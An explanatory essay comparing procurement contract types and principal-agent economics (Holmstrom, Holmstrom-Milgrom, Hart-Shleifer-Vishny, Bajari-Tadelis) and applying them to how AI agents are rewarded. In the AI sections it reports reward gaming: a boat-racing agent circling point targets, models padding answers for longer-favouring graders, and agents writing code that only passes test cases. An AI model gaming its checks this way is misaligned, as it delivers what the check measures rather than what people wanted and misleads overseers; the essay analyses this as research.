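# Fixed-price, time-and-materials and outcome-based contracts as incentive models for work delegated to AI agents

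## The contract types and how they apply to AI agents

A contract type sets how much the buyer, who delegates the work, pays the supplier, who does it, and what has to happen before payment is due. Purchasing departments mostly choose between a fixed price for a finished deliverable and payment for time and materials. Other types split cost overruns between the two sides, pay for an end result, or award a prize to the best of several entrants. Buyers developed these rules for people and firms, but companies now also delegate work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Economists usually call the buyer the "principal" and the supplier the "agent", but "buyer" and "supplier" are less confusing here because "agent" now commonly means an AI system.

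### Six ways to pay for one job

Suppose a company receives customer records from its regional offices as spreadsheets and wants a tool that loads them into a central database. It hires an outside developer to build the tool and writes a statement of work, which describes what the developer must deliver. The developer expects the job to take 100 hours, each of which costs it $80, and wants to make a $2,000 profit.

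Under a *fixed-price contract*, the company pays the developer an agreed $10,000 once it accepts the tool, whether the work took 70 hours or 130. Under a *time-and-materials contract*, the company pays $100 an hour, which includes the developer's profit, and covers any materials at cost. Under a *cost-plus contract*, the company reimburses the developer's actual costs and adds a fee, which may be fixed, here at $2,000. Under a *target-cost contract*, the two sides agree on an expected cost of $8,000 and a fee for meeting it, then share any savings or overruns. Builders call this pain-gain sharing.

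One formula covers most of this. Let C be the actual cost, T the target cost, F the fee, and s the *share rate*, the fraction of each saved or overspent dollar that falls to the supplier:

payment = C + F + s × (T − C)

With s = 1, the actual cost cancels out and the payment is T + F, a fixed price of $10,000. With s = 0, the payment is C + F, which is cost-plus with a fixed fee. Time-and-materials also fits, though a little awkwardly. If the developer charges $100 an hour and its cost is $80 an hour, the payment is 1.25 × C. This corresponds to a share rate of minus 0.25, so each hour the developer saves reduces its profit by $20.

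US law forbids federal agencies to pay cost plus a percentage of cost, which has exactly this structure, but allows time-and-materials contracts. The *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the US government's purchasing rules, contains both provisions. The difference is that a time-and-materials contract fixes the hourly rate in advance, so a supplier that finds cheaper staff keeps the gain, and its interests conflict with the buyer's only over the number of hours. To control the hours, the regulation requires a ceiling price, which the supplier exceeds at its own risk, and government surveillance of the work.

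Under an *outcome-based contract*, the company pays for the result it wanted from the tool. It might pay $2 for each file that loads during the first year without staff having to repair it, which again comes to $10,000 for 5,000 files. With a *prize*, the company offers $10,000 for the best tool submitted by a certain date. Several developers each build one at their own expense, and only the winner is paid.

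| Contract type | What triggers payment | Who bears a cost overrun | What the buyer must be able to observe | Developer's profit if the job takes 130 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, $10,000 | The company accepts the tool | Developer | Whether the tool meets the statement of work | −$400 |
| Time-and-materials, $100 an hour | Hours worked and materials bought | Company, up to any ceiling | The hours, and whether the developer used them well | $2,600 |
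| Cost-plus, $2,000 fixed fee | Costs the developer incurs | Company | The developer's accounts | $2,000 |
| Target cost, $8,000, equal shares | Costs incurred, adjusted against the target | Both, half each | The accounts, and whether the target was realistic | $800 |
| Outcome-based, $2 a file | Each file that loads in live use without repair | Developer | Results in live use, and what caused them | −$400 if 5,000 files load |
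| Prize, $10,000 | The company ranks the entry first | Each entrant, for its own costs | The quality of every entry, well enough to rank them | −$400 for the winner, −$10,400 for a loser |

The Federal Acquisition Regulation arranges the cost-based types as a range, from firm fixed price, where the supplier has full responsibility for its costs, to cost-plus with a fixed fee, where it has very little. Fixed price is the default for federal buyers. An executive order of April 2026 requires agency heads to approve most large contracts of other kinds in writing, though research and development contracts are exempt. The "fixed-price" label can mislead, because the regulation also describes a "firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort" contract, under which the government pays a set sum for a set amount of effort on a loosely described problem. The 2026 order groups this type with time-and-materials contracts.

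Outcome-based contracting has the loosest definition of the six. *Beyond impact bonds*, from the Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at Oxford, requires payment to be contingent on achieving outcomes that the parties defined beforehand. The official US definition, which Finkenstadt and Cummins (2026) quote in *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government*, describes a collaborative framework for delivering defined outcomes and does not mention payment. The payment condition is what matters for comparing incentives. Finkenstadt and Cummins also separate contracts for availability from contracts for economic results. For the import tool, the first kind would pay for the hours the tool is running, and the second would pay a share of the staff costs it saves.

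The more remote an outcome is from the supplier's work, the more other factors affect it. If the regional offices change their file format in March, the developer's income drops through no fault of its own. The Government Outcomes Lab's *Setting and measuring outcomes* warns buyers about such outside influences and about "cherry picking", where a provider concentrates on the cases most likely to succeed. A developer paid $2 a file could do this by concentrating on making the tool work for the three offices with the tidiest files.

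### Why the statement of work is incomplete

The company's statement of work might read: "The tool shall import customer records from the regional offices' spreadsheets into the central database." This doesn't specify what should happen when two offices send the same customer with different addresses, or when the power fails halfway through a file. A longer document would cover those two cases but still miss others.

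Economists call a contract *complete* if it specifies what the supplier receives for every action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why nobody writes one. People fail to think of every circumstance, and drafting terms for more of them costs more than it is worth. Some terms are too expensive to enforce, and some qualities are impossible to describe in words that a court could apply; "readable code" is a fair example. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or because raising the point would give away private information. A developer who knows that the offices' date formats conflict may keep quiet until the price is settled.

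The acceptance check, which is the test, review or grader that decides whether the supplier gets paid, is narrower still. The company might load twenty sample files and compare the records. If those files are clean, the check won't show how the tool handles duplicates or whether it copies customer names into an unprotected log. *Unchecked quality* is whatever the buyer values and the check does not measure. *Quality shading* is cutting unchecked quality while still passing the check, and *minimum-compliance delivery* is work that passes the check and does little or nothing beyond it. Fink and Lichtenstein (2014), in *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing*, note that a fixed price may lead a vendor to save money on quality, because quality is harder to measure than cost.

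Even a large buyer with plenty of lawyers can make the same mistake. Finkenstadt and Cummins describe the F-35 fighter programme, where the US government paid suppliers incentive fees for on-time delivery. The terms allowed a partial fee for aircraft up to 60 days late, and the programme provisionally accepted 174 aircraft without combat-capable software. By early 2025 about 52 percent of the F-35A fleet was fit for its missions, against a target of 80 percent. Many things besides the fees reduce a fleet's readiness, so the figure does not measure their effect, but the case shows that meeting a delivery date can be very different from providing what the buyer wanted.

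Most commerce works despite gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to law, custom and the wish for repeat business, which fill the gaps. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday does not mention rotten peas, but no court would make the buyer pay for them. An import tool that deletes the old database would fail by the same unwritten standards, even if the statement of work never mentioned deletion.

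### AI agents, graders and rewards

The same company could give the job to an AI agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers build agents by using code known as scaffolding to connect a model to tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. To build the import tool, the agent would read the company's existing code, write new code, run it, look at the errors, and repeat until it reports that it has finished.

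Much of how an agent works is learned through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by scored trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and a *grader* gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who want to train a model on their own tasks, describes this as gradual change that comes from sampling many answers and choosing the best. According to the guide, the model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce, and lucky guesses must not score highly, because that would reward bad reasoning. A grader can simply pass or fail an answer, but OpenAI also allows scores anywhere between 0 and 1, so a half-right answer can get partial credit.

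*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes three kinds of grader. Code can grade work, for instance by running tests, which is fast and cheap but can reject a valid solution that the test's writer did not foresee. Another language model can score the work against written criteria, which suits open-ended work better but gives less consistent results. People give the most trusted judgments but are slow and expensive. Developers can extend human judgments to more answers with a *reward model*. They collect people's ratings of a limited number of answers and train a separate model to predict how a person would rate a new one. The predicted rating then serves as the reward.

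Each of these is an acceptance check and has the same gaps as other acceptance checks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards fail to capture what people want for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete, and that this failure is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In their example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

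Tests can also fail good work. Anthropic reports that one of its models "failed" a flight-booking test because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. In another benchmark, some tasks asked for a script without naming a file path, but the tests checked for it at one particular path. A supplier refused payment because of such a test would have a good case in court.

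The comparison with contracts requires only that training a model on a check shapes its behaviour toward passing that check. One objection is that a developer has interests of its own before it signs anything, while a model does not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this objection and answer that a conflict of interest appears once a model is trained on a reward that differs from what people want, because the model then scores well on that reward at their expense. This seems right, but it does not establish that a model wants its reward the way a developer wants to be paid.

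A reinforcement-learning system that started from nothing, like the boat racer, had no customs to draw on to fill gaps in its objective. Language models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of ordinary expectations about what a competent job includes. Only experiments can settle how much of those expectations survives training on a narrow grader.

### Three places where something like payment occurs

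Arguments about "paying" AI agents often run together three arrangements that involve different parties.

The incentive that shapes the model is its reward in training. In this analogy the model is the supplier, and the reward is a score rather than money. If the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is the same whether the attempt took a thousand tokens or a million. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and its closest equivalent to hours worked.) The developer can also subtract something for length or give partial credit, and either choice changes the terms of the contract.

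After a deployed agent completes a task, the customer uses a test suite or a human review to decide whether to accept the result. Passing this check usually has no immediate effect on the model, because its parameters stay fixed after training. The customer's request can, however, include a budget or a standard that the agent takes into account. The agent may also behave as though its training rewards still applied, because they formed its habits.

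The price is the money the customer pays the provider, the company that runs the model. The provider has its own costs and shareholders. Providers commonly bill by the token or by subscription, and some have begun to charge by outcome. They also mostly set the terms, as *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) points out, whereas in economic theory the buyer usually designs the contract. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) argues that billing for computing effort puts an agent's aims in conflict with the buyer's.

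That argument depends on a link between the provider's income and the agent's conduct. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) supply one by assuming that agents act like firms that maximise income minus cost, either because providers design them that way or because training passes on the provider's goals. They acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. The assumption is reasonable for choices the provider makes directly, such as sending a request to a cheaper model without telling the customer. It is much less secure for the agent's own choices during a task, because changing the price list does not by itself change the model.

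The three arrangements can therefore follow different contract types at once. For example, a developer might train an agent on pass/fail tests, which resembles a fixed price. The company has the agent write the import tool and an engineer review the code, and the provider bills by the token, which resembles time-and-materials. If the agent gets stuck and uses three times the expected tokens, the company pays for the overrun, even though the pass/fail reward did not encourage long work. If the provider then switches to a flat fee for each accepted tool, the provider bears the overrun instead, but the agent works as before until somebody retrains it or changes its settings.

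Asking whether AI agents are fixed-price or hourly workers is of little use without saying which of the three arrangements is meant. The narrower question is which contract type a graded agent task resembles, in training and in use, given its grader and any penalty or charge for length. The other question is whether an agent trained by passing checks behaves as buyers fear suppliers will on such terms, delivering what the check measures and little more.

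## Economic models of fixed-price and effort-based payment

Buyers fear minimum-compliance delivery because they suspect that suppliers profit from it, but whether suppliers do depends on the payment rule. Under the general formula for the payment, P = F + C + s(T − C), the supplier's profit is F + s(T − C), so every dollar it saves adds s dollars to its profit. A fixed-price supplier keeps the whole dollar (s = 1), and a supplier on cost-plus with a fixed fee gains nothing by saving (s = 0). Under time-and-materials, the buyer pays (1 + m)C, where m is the supplier's margin, so the supplier's profit, mC, grows with every extra hour. This gives the supplier no financial reason to leave work out and some reason to add unnecessary work.

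### What cutting quality is worth to the supplier

Suppose a job consists of 90 units of work that the acceptance check covers and 10 units of unchecked quality. Each unit costs the supplier 1, and each unit of unchecked quality is worth 3 to the buyer. For the import tool, the unchecked units might be the handling of duplicate customers, clear error messages and notes for maintainers. The supplier charges either a fixed price of 125 or its costs plus 25 percent, so an honest job costs the buyer 125 either way.

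Leaving out one unit of unchecked quality saves 1 and raises the supplier's profit by s × 1. It may also lose the supplier some future business, if the buyer notices the gap or tells others about it. Call that future profit r per unit. The supplier cuts quality when

s × 1 > r

If the buyer will never return and cannot warn anyone, r is close to zero and any positive share rate is enough. The table uses r = 0.4.

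| Payment rule | Supplier's net gain from cutting one unit | Units cut | Value the buyer loses | Joint loss (lost value minus saved cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price (s = 1) | 0.6 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Target cost, equal shares (s = 0.5) | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Cost-plus, fixed fee (s = 0) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time-and-materials (m = 0.25) | −0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0, before any padding |

Under the fixed price, the buyer pays 125 for a job worth 30 less than expected, and the supplier's profit rises from 25 to 35. Halving the share rate does not help here, because every unit costs the same, so the supplier cuts all of them or none. On a real job, some units cost more to provide than others, and a lower share rate would keep the supplier from cutting the cheaper ones.

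Under hourly payment, the buyer can lose money to padding. Each padded unit costs the buyer 1.25 and earns the supplier 0.25, and the remaining 1 is wasted effort if the work was actually done. On a job that should cost 100, 24 padded units, an overrun of about a quarter, cost the buyer 30, the same as the loss from shading. If bidders expect to shade quality and competition pushes the fixed price down to 115, the buyer's net loss from shading is only 20, which 16 padded units would match. The buyer therefore has to guess how much the supplier would pad and compare that with how much could be lost on quality that goes unchecked.

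The result also depends heavily on each unit being worth 3 to the buyer. If the ten units were worth only 0.5 each, as might be true of work on an elaborate welcome screen, a fixed-price supplier that dropped them would save 10 and the buyer would lose 5. Fixed-price suppliers therefore have the same incentive to cut wasteful work as to cut quality.

### Hidden effort and risk

The formal theory began with risk, which the example leaves out. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models a supplier who chooses an effort level a that the buyer cannot see. The buyer sees only the outcome x, which depends on effort and luck, and promises to pay w(x). The supplier dislikes risk and, for the same pay, prefers to work less. The buyer looks for the pay rule that leaves it best off, subject to two constraints: the supplier must expect to do at least as well as it could elsewhere, and must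 find it in its own interest to choose the effort the buyer is counting on.

For a buyer that does not mind risk, the solution is

1/U′(w(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)

U′ is the value of one more dollar to the supplier, f is the probability density of outcome x at effort a, and f_a is the rate at which that density changes with effort. The constants λ and μ come from the two constraints. If μ were zero, pay would be the same for every outcome and the buyer would carry all the risk. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive, so the buyer should pay more after outcomes that effort makes more likely and less after outcomes that effort makes less likely, even though the supplier then bears risk and must be paid extra for it.

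One of his examples is a repairer whose effort determines a machine's average running time before it breaks down. If the buyer could see the effort, it would pay a flat 1/4 and the repairer would supply an effort of 1. If the buyer can't see it, the best possible pay rule is (1/4 + x/2)² for a running time of x. Effort then falls to 1/2, and the weighted sum of the two sides' welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16.

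*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), lists three cases in which the buyer loses nothing by being unable to observe the supplier's effort: luck plays no part in the outcome, the supplier is indifferent to risk, or some bad outcomes are possible only if the supplier slacked. In the first case, the buyer can pay a set amount if the outcome reaches the required level and nothing if it falls short. This is a fixed price with a pass/fail acceptance check. It works perfectly in this model because the check covers everything the buyer wants, so the supplier has no unchecked quality to cut.

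Holmstrom also showed that any further signal, however noisy, improves the contract if it gives information about effort that the outcome alone does not. This could be a reason for a company buying an import tool to read the developer's test logs as well as count the records that load. The same logic explains deductibles in insurance. Where precautions reduce the chance of a break-in but not the size of the loss, the policyholder should pay a fixed amount towards any claim and the insurer the rest, because the size of the loss gives no further information about how careful the policyholder was.

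### Work the buyer cannot measure

Multiple tasks change the advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a supplier several tasks that compete for its attention and let the buyer measure only some of them. If the tasks did not compete, the best bonus rate for each would be its marginal value to the buyer, reduced by an allowance for risk. When they do compete, the bonus on a measured task also has to reflect what it draws attention away from. With no measurement error, the best rate for a measured task next to an unmeasured one is

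bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the buyer's values for a little more of the measured task and the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the supplier's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose B₁ is 2 and B₂ is 3. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best bonus falls from 2, its value with no displacement, to 0.5. If it displaces two thirds of a unit, the best bonus is zero. The displacement can also be negative. For example, a developer who must understand the code to pass the tests may find it easier to write good notes, in which case a strong bonus for passing tests improves the notes too.

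Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result concerns a home-improvement contractor. The buyer can measure whether the work finishes on time but not attention to detail, courtesy or helpful advice. The model assumes that the contractor enjoys work up to a point, that an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and that the job is worthless without any attention to detail. Without a bonus, the contractor works until work stops being pleasant and is willing to divide the time between punctuality and detail as the buyer wishes. Even a small bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to spend all its time on punctuality, the only task that earns extra money, and the buyer gets a worthless job. A penalty for punctuality also fails, because the contractor then ignores the deadline and works less overall. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor that does not mind risk.

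The assumptions are extreme, particularly that a job done without attention to detail has no value. Under milder assumptions, the best bonus would be small instead of zero. Still, the result fits a pattern in real contracts. Commercial construction contracts often include a bonus for finishing on time, but home-improvement contracts rarely do, even though delays can be miserable for homeowners. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and monitor quality. They concede another explanation, that homeowners change their minds too often for a deadline clause to hold.

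Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendation of a "fixed wage" is an argument against a fixed price, because a fixed-price supplier keeps the money saved by skipping a step and a worker on a fixed wage does not. The share rate s is in effect a bonus for saving money, a task that is easy to measure. The model therefore favours a low share rate where unmeasured quality matters, and they cite work by Laffont and Tirole that uses concern for quality to explain cost-plus contracts. Time-and-materials also distorts incentives, since the margin m is a bonus for hours.

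As another remedy, they suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the rest for steady pay. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström concluded that it is usually best to avoid strong financial incentives inside firms. His example was Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses.

### Cost cutting that harms quality

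A supplier that cuts corners may also be the one most likely to find a better way of doing the job. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models both possibilities. A government can hire a private contractor or a public employee to run a prison, under a contract that describes a basic service at a set price. Whoever runs the prison can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort i into improving quality, which adds β(i) net of its own costs. The contract is too vague to forbid the cost cutting or require the improvements.

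The best outcome for everyone together satisfies

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

so that the last unit of effort on each activity produces one unit of net benefit. A private contractor controls the prison and can cut costs without asking. It keeps the saving and bears none of the quality loss, so it continues until c′(e) = 1, which is too far. To be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally. The contractor therefore stops at β′(i)/2 = 1, which is too soon. A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The employee takes account of harm to quality when cutting costs, but receives at most half of any gain, and less if the government could use the idea without the person who had it.

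A contractor's excessive cost-cutting can cancel the entire gain from the savings. Suppose effort e spent on cutting costs saves 20√e and reduces quality by e. The net gain is largest at e = 25, where savings of 100, minus 25 in lost quality and 25 in effort, leave 50. The contractor instead chooses e = 100, which saves 200 but reduces quality by 100 and uses 100 of effort. The contractor is 100 better off and the public is 100 worse off, so the net gain is zero. A public employee whom the government cannot replace chooses e of about 11, for a net gain of about 44.

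The public employee does better in this case, but Hart and colleagues prove more generally that costs are always lower under the private contractor, while quality may be higher or lower. Quality is higher if cost cutting does little damage, because the contractor also has a stronger incentive to improve the service. They assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, before counting effort, which favors private contracting. The ten units of unchecked quality that cost 1 and are worth 3 would break this assumption, and cases like that make the private contractor look worse.

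Competition can remove the problem. If customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers, a supplier that lowers quality has to accept a lower price, so its interests match everyone else's. A high value of r has this effect in the shading example. The effect depends on customers noticing lower quality, which is least likely for the qualities that an acceptance check also misses.

Hart and colleagues compare forms of ownership, not payment rules, and assume the parties cannot share costs because no court could verify them. In their model, the private contractor works for something very close to a fixed price. The public employee only roughly resembles an hourly supplier, and has no reason to pad hours.

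### Complex projects and changes of plan

The analysis so far assumes that the job itself does not change. Building projects often change after work starts, when the drawings turn out to be wrong, the ground is softer than expected or the owner wants something different. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) presents a model built around such changes, and *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) restates it compactly.

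The buyer makes two decisions. It chooses how thoroughly to design the project, which determines the probability p that the plans cover whatever comes up. It also chooses between a fixed price and cost-plus. Thorough design is expensive, and more so for complex projects. A fixed price gives the supplier a reason to keep costs down, so the work itself is cheaper. If the plans turn out to have a gap, however, the two sides must renegotiate. The supplier knows what the change will really cost and the buyer does not, so they haggle and lose some of the project's value. Under cost-plus, the supplier makes the change and sends the bill. For a given design, a fixed price is the better choice when

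cost saved by the fixed price > (1 − p) × extra value lost in renegotiation

If a fixed price saves 10 and a gap in the plans would waste an extra 40, a fixed price is better as long as the chance of a gap is below 25 percent. Getting the chance that low is too expensive on a complex project, so the buyer leaves the design less complete and uses cost-plus. On a simple project, the buyer writes full plans and asks for a fixed price. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimates the losses from changes at about ten percent of the winning bid in highway paving.

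This argument does not involve quality shading. When the plans cover what happens, the buyer receives the full value of the project under either contract, so the argument favors cost-plus for complex work only because changes are difficult to make.

Chakravarty and MacLeod (2006, *Construction Contracts*) object that standard building contracts already deal with much of the trouble with changing a fixed-price job. Under the American Institute of Architects' forms, the owner can order changes without the supplier's consent, and the supplier must make them in return for the documented extra cost. In one example, a homeowner agrees to pay $5,000 to have a house painted pink, then learns that local rules require grey and carry a $10,000 fine. If the painter could insist on the original contract, it could demand much of the $10,000 for agreeing to switch. Under the standard terms, the owner pays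 an extra $1,000 for the wasted paint, and the painter still makes the $1,000 profit it expected. Chakravarty and MacLeod conclude that a fixed price with these terms is efficient whenever designing in advance is worth the cost, and that cost-plus suits projects where it is not. On their account, complexity alone does not rule out a fixed price.

### Where the models disagree

Suppose a company wants a supplier to merge duplicate customer records. The instructions take three lines and are unlikely to change, but if the supplier merges records belonging to different people, nobody will notice for months. Bajari and Tadelis's model favours a fixed price because the job is simple, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model favours weak incentives to save money because nobody can check the most important aspect of quality at delivery.

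In the second case, a company replaces its payroll system while the tax rules are changing. The project is complex and the plans will be wrong, but staff can check every payslip against the old system's. The models' recommendations are the reverse of those in the first case. Strong incentives are fairly safe in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because the buyer can measure the result, while Bajari and Tadelis's model favors cost-plus because the plans will have to change. Chakravarty and MacLeod would accept a fixed price if the company kept the right to order changes at cost.

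Hart and colleagues differ from Holmstrom and Milgrom on whether strong incentives damage quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom usually treat attention as limited, so attention given to saving money is taken from quality. Hart and colleagues treat cost cutting and quality improvement as separate efforts, and a fixed-price contractor may do more of both. Which assumption is more realistic probably varies by trade, but limited attention seems to fit a developer with a deadline better. Risk, which is central to the 1979 model, is another reason to avoid a fixed price, unrelated to quality. A small firm may charge a lot for bearing the chance of an overrun that a large buyer would hardly notice.

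### From suppliers to AI agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who compared badly specified rewards with incomplete contracts, draw on the same literature for advice about AI. They point out that designers often treat several tasks as one. For example, "get coffee" really means "get coffee and don't hurt anyone in the break room". Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is much harder. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom, they suggest that designers should sometimes weaken or omit the reward for speed so that it does not overwhelm a less reliable reward for courtesy. They also borrow the idea of selling the firm to the supplier, which for an AI system means rewarding it for the wider results of its work as well as for the narrow task.

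In another of their examples, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its way, while a person paid only for moving boxes walks around it. The law and custom that fill gaps in human contracts act like a large r in the shading example. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison to language models, treating an action and its reward as the contract. In one failure it describes, which resembles padding, a model learns to write long answers because they score higher, even though they are no more useful.

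None of the four economic models describes a supplier whose effort has no cost, so what follows is inference from them. An agent in training might receive 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, with no penalty for using tokens. This resembles a fixed price, but a fixed-price supplier shades quality because it keeps what it saves, and this agent has no savings to keep. In the condition s × cost > r, the cost is zero, so the left side is zero. The agent gets the same reward whether or not its code handles duplicate customers, so it has no incentive to provide unchecked quality, but no reason to reduce it either.

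Holmstrom noted that the incentive problem he studied disappears if effort is no burden to the supplier up to some limit and impossible beyond it, because the supplier will then work up to the limit for flat pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a home-improvement contractor paid a fixed wage is willing to divide its time however the buyer likes. A trained agent may be similar, and how much unchecked work it does may depend on its instructions and the habits it absorbed from human writing.

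A weakness of this argument is that training reinforces whatever passes the check, so any feature that makes passing less likely will become rarer, even if tokens are free. For example, careful validation might reject an untidy file that the tests expect the tool to load. An agent might also pass by writing code that handles only the test cases, and training would reinforce that. Quality can therefore decline even when lower quality saves no money, but only where quality conflicts with passing the check.

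A token penalty brings back the incentive of a fixed-price supplier, who can save money by cutting either waste or quality. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and the developer subtracts 0.01 for every thousand tokens used. An agent that passes after 40,000 tokens scores 0.60. If it used 5,000 of those tokens to handle duplicates, which no test covers, skipping that work would raise its score to 0.65. The penalty will stop padding, which may be why the developer added it, but it will also discourage useful work that no test covers, because the training procedure cannot distinguish the two.

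A token limit has this effect only when it is tight. If passing the tests takes about 80,000 tokens, a limit of 200,000 changes little. With a limit of 85,000, an agent that uses 5,000 on duplicates has none left to repair a failed test, so unchecked work takes tokens the agent may need to pass. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of limited attention.

Other parts of the theory apply less well to AI agents. Standard training aims to maximize average reward, so Holmstrom's allowance for a risk-averse supplier has no obvious counterpart. Agents do not usually hold out for more money when the buyer changes the job, which removes much of the haggling that counts against a fixed price in Bajari and Tadelis's model. But the plans still have gaps, and an agent that cannot ask questions has to guess how to fill them. A provider that charges a flat fee per accepted task also has a motive to tighten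 token limits, so the customer could get skimped work even if the agent's training never encouraged it to cut corners.

### Predictions

If this reasoning is right, experiments and records should show the following:

- Agents trained on pass/fail tests with no charge for tokens do about as much unchecked work as they did before that training, except where the work makes passing less likely.
- Adding a token penalty, or tightening a budget until it binds, reduces unchecked quality before it reduces the pass rate.
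- The loss is greatest for qualities that take many tokens and that the instructions do not mention.
- Graders that favour longer answers produce padding.
- Adding a quality to the acceptance check improves that quality, and under a tight budget it worsens the ones still unchecked.
- Changing what the customer pays has no effect on the agent's work if the model, its instructions and its token limits stay the same.

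## Economic models of cost sharing and prizes

A target-cost contract, with a share rate between 0 and 1, encourages less shading than a fixed price and allows less padding than cost-plus. Suppose the buyer and supplier agree on a target cost (T) of 100, a fee (F) of 8 and equal shares (s = 0.5). If the job costs 80, the buyer pays 80 + 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 98. If it costs 120, the buyer pays 120 + 8 − 0.5 × 20 = 118.

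| Actual cost | Buyer pays | Supplier's profit | Profit as a share of the payment | Profit under a fixed price of 108 | Profit under cost plus a fee of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98 | 18 | 18.4% | 28 | 8 |
| 100 | 108 | 8 | 7.4% | 8 | 8 |
| 120 | 118 | −2 | −1.7% | −12 | 8 |

Government contracts often add a ceiling price. GAO's *Incentive Contracts* (1987), a review by the US Congress's auditors, gives an example with a target cost of $5 million, a target profit of $500,000, a ceiling price of $6 million and a one-quarter share for the supplier. Once costs pass about $5.67 million, the supplier bears every extra dollar, so its share rate jumps from 0.25 to 1. A supplier past that point has as much reason to cut corners as one on a fixed price. Of the 62 finished contracts that GAO examined, 13 reached the ceiling.

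### Shading and padding under shared costs

In the shading example, the supplier cuts a unit of unchecked quality when s is greater than r, the future profit it would lose per unit. The supplier pads costs when v, the value to it of a dollar of padding apart from the contract, is greater than s. A higher s therefore makes padding less likely, the opposite of its effect on shading. An aircraft company, for example, might want to keep engineers on its payroll between projects. If it assigns them to a contract that doesn't need them, the buyer pays part of their salaries. *A Reappraisal of Cost Incentives in Defense Contracts* (Cross, 1966) describes this practice among weapons makers.

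Raising the share rate therefore discourages padding and encourages shading. Suppose a job includes ten units of unchecked quality, with r running from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, and ten one-dollar opportunities to pad, with v covering the same range. A fixed-price supplier cuts all ten units and pads nothing, while a cost-plus supplier cuts none and takes all ten opportunities to pad. With equal shares, the supplier cuts five units and takes five opportunities to pad. It cuts the five units whose loss the buyer is least likely to notice, which may be the ones that matter most.

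Cost sharing is not always the best compromise. If each unit of quality costs 1 and is worth 3, the joint loss is 20 under the fixed price, 11.25 with equal shares and 5 under cost-plus. If each unit is worth 1.2, the fixed price has the smallest loss. Equal sharing beats both the fixed price and cost-plus only when a unit is worth between 1.25 and 1.75.

### Inflating the target

The supplier can also earn more by raising the target than by lowering its costs. Fisher (1968), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Incentive Contracting*, shows this for contracts whose fee is a percentage p of the target cost. The supplier's profit is then

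profit = p × T + s × (T − C)

Suppose a supplier's profit is a fee of p times the target cost plus a share s of any savings below the target. Cutting the actual cost by a dollar adds s to profit, while raising the target by a dollar adds p + s. With p at 8 percent and s at 0.5, the gains are 50 cents and 58 cents. A supplier that expects a job to cost 100 and persuades the buyer to set the target at 120 makes 19.6, with 9.6 from the fee and 10 from its share of the savings. A supplier with an honest target of 100 that cut the cost to 80 would make 18, and the records would show both contracts as 20 under target.

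Fisher notes that a supplier can keep raising the target after signing by proposing changes to the specification and negotiating a price for each. Suppliers also want compensation for the risk of overruns, and because high profit rates are politically awkward for a defence ministry, that compensation may take the form of an inflated target instead.

Competitive bidding should remove the inflation, but under cost-plus it can push targets too low. Cross describes a firm that bids for a cost-plus job with a $1 million target and a 6 percent fee, and is willing to accept $10,000 less profit. It could lower the fee to 5 percent, for a total price of $1,050,000, or keep the 6 percent and state a target of about $833,000, which gives the same $50,000 fee and a total price of about $883,000. A buyer that compares total prices will prefer the second offer, and the job will then overrun its target.

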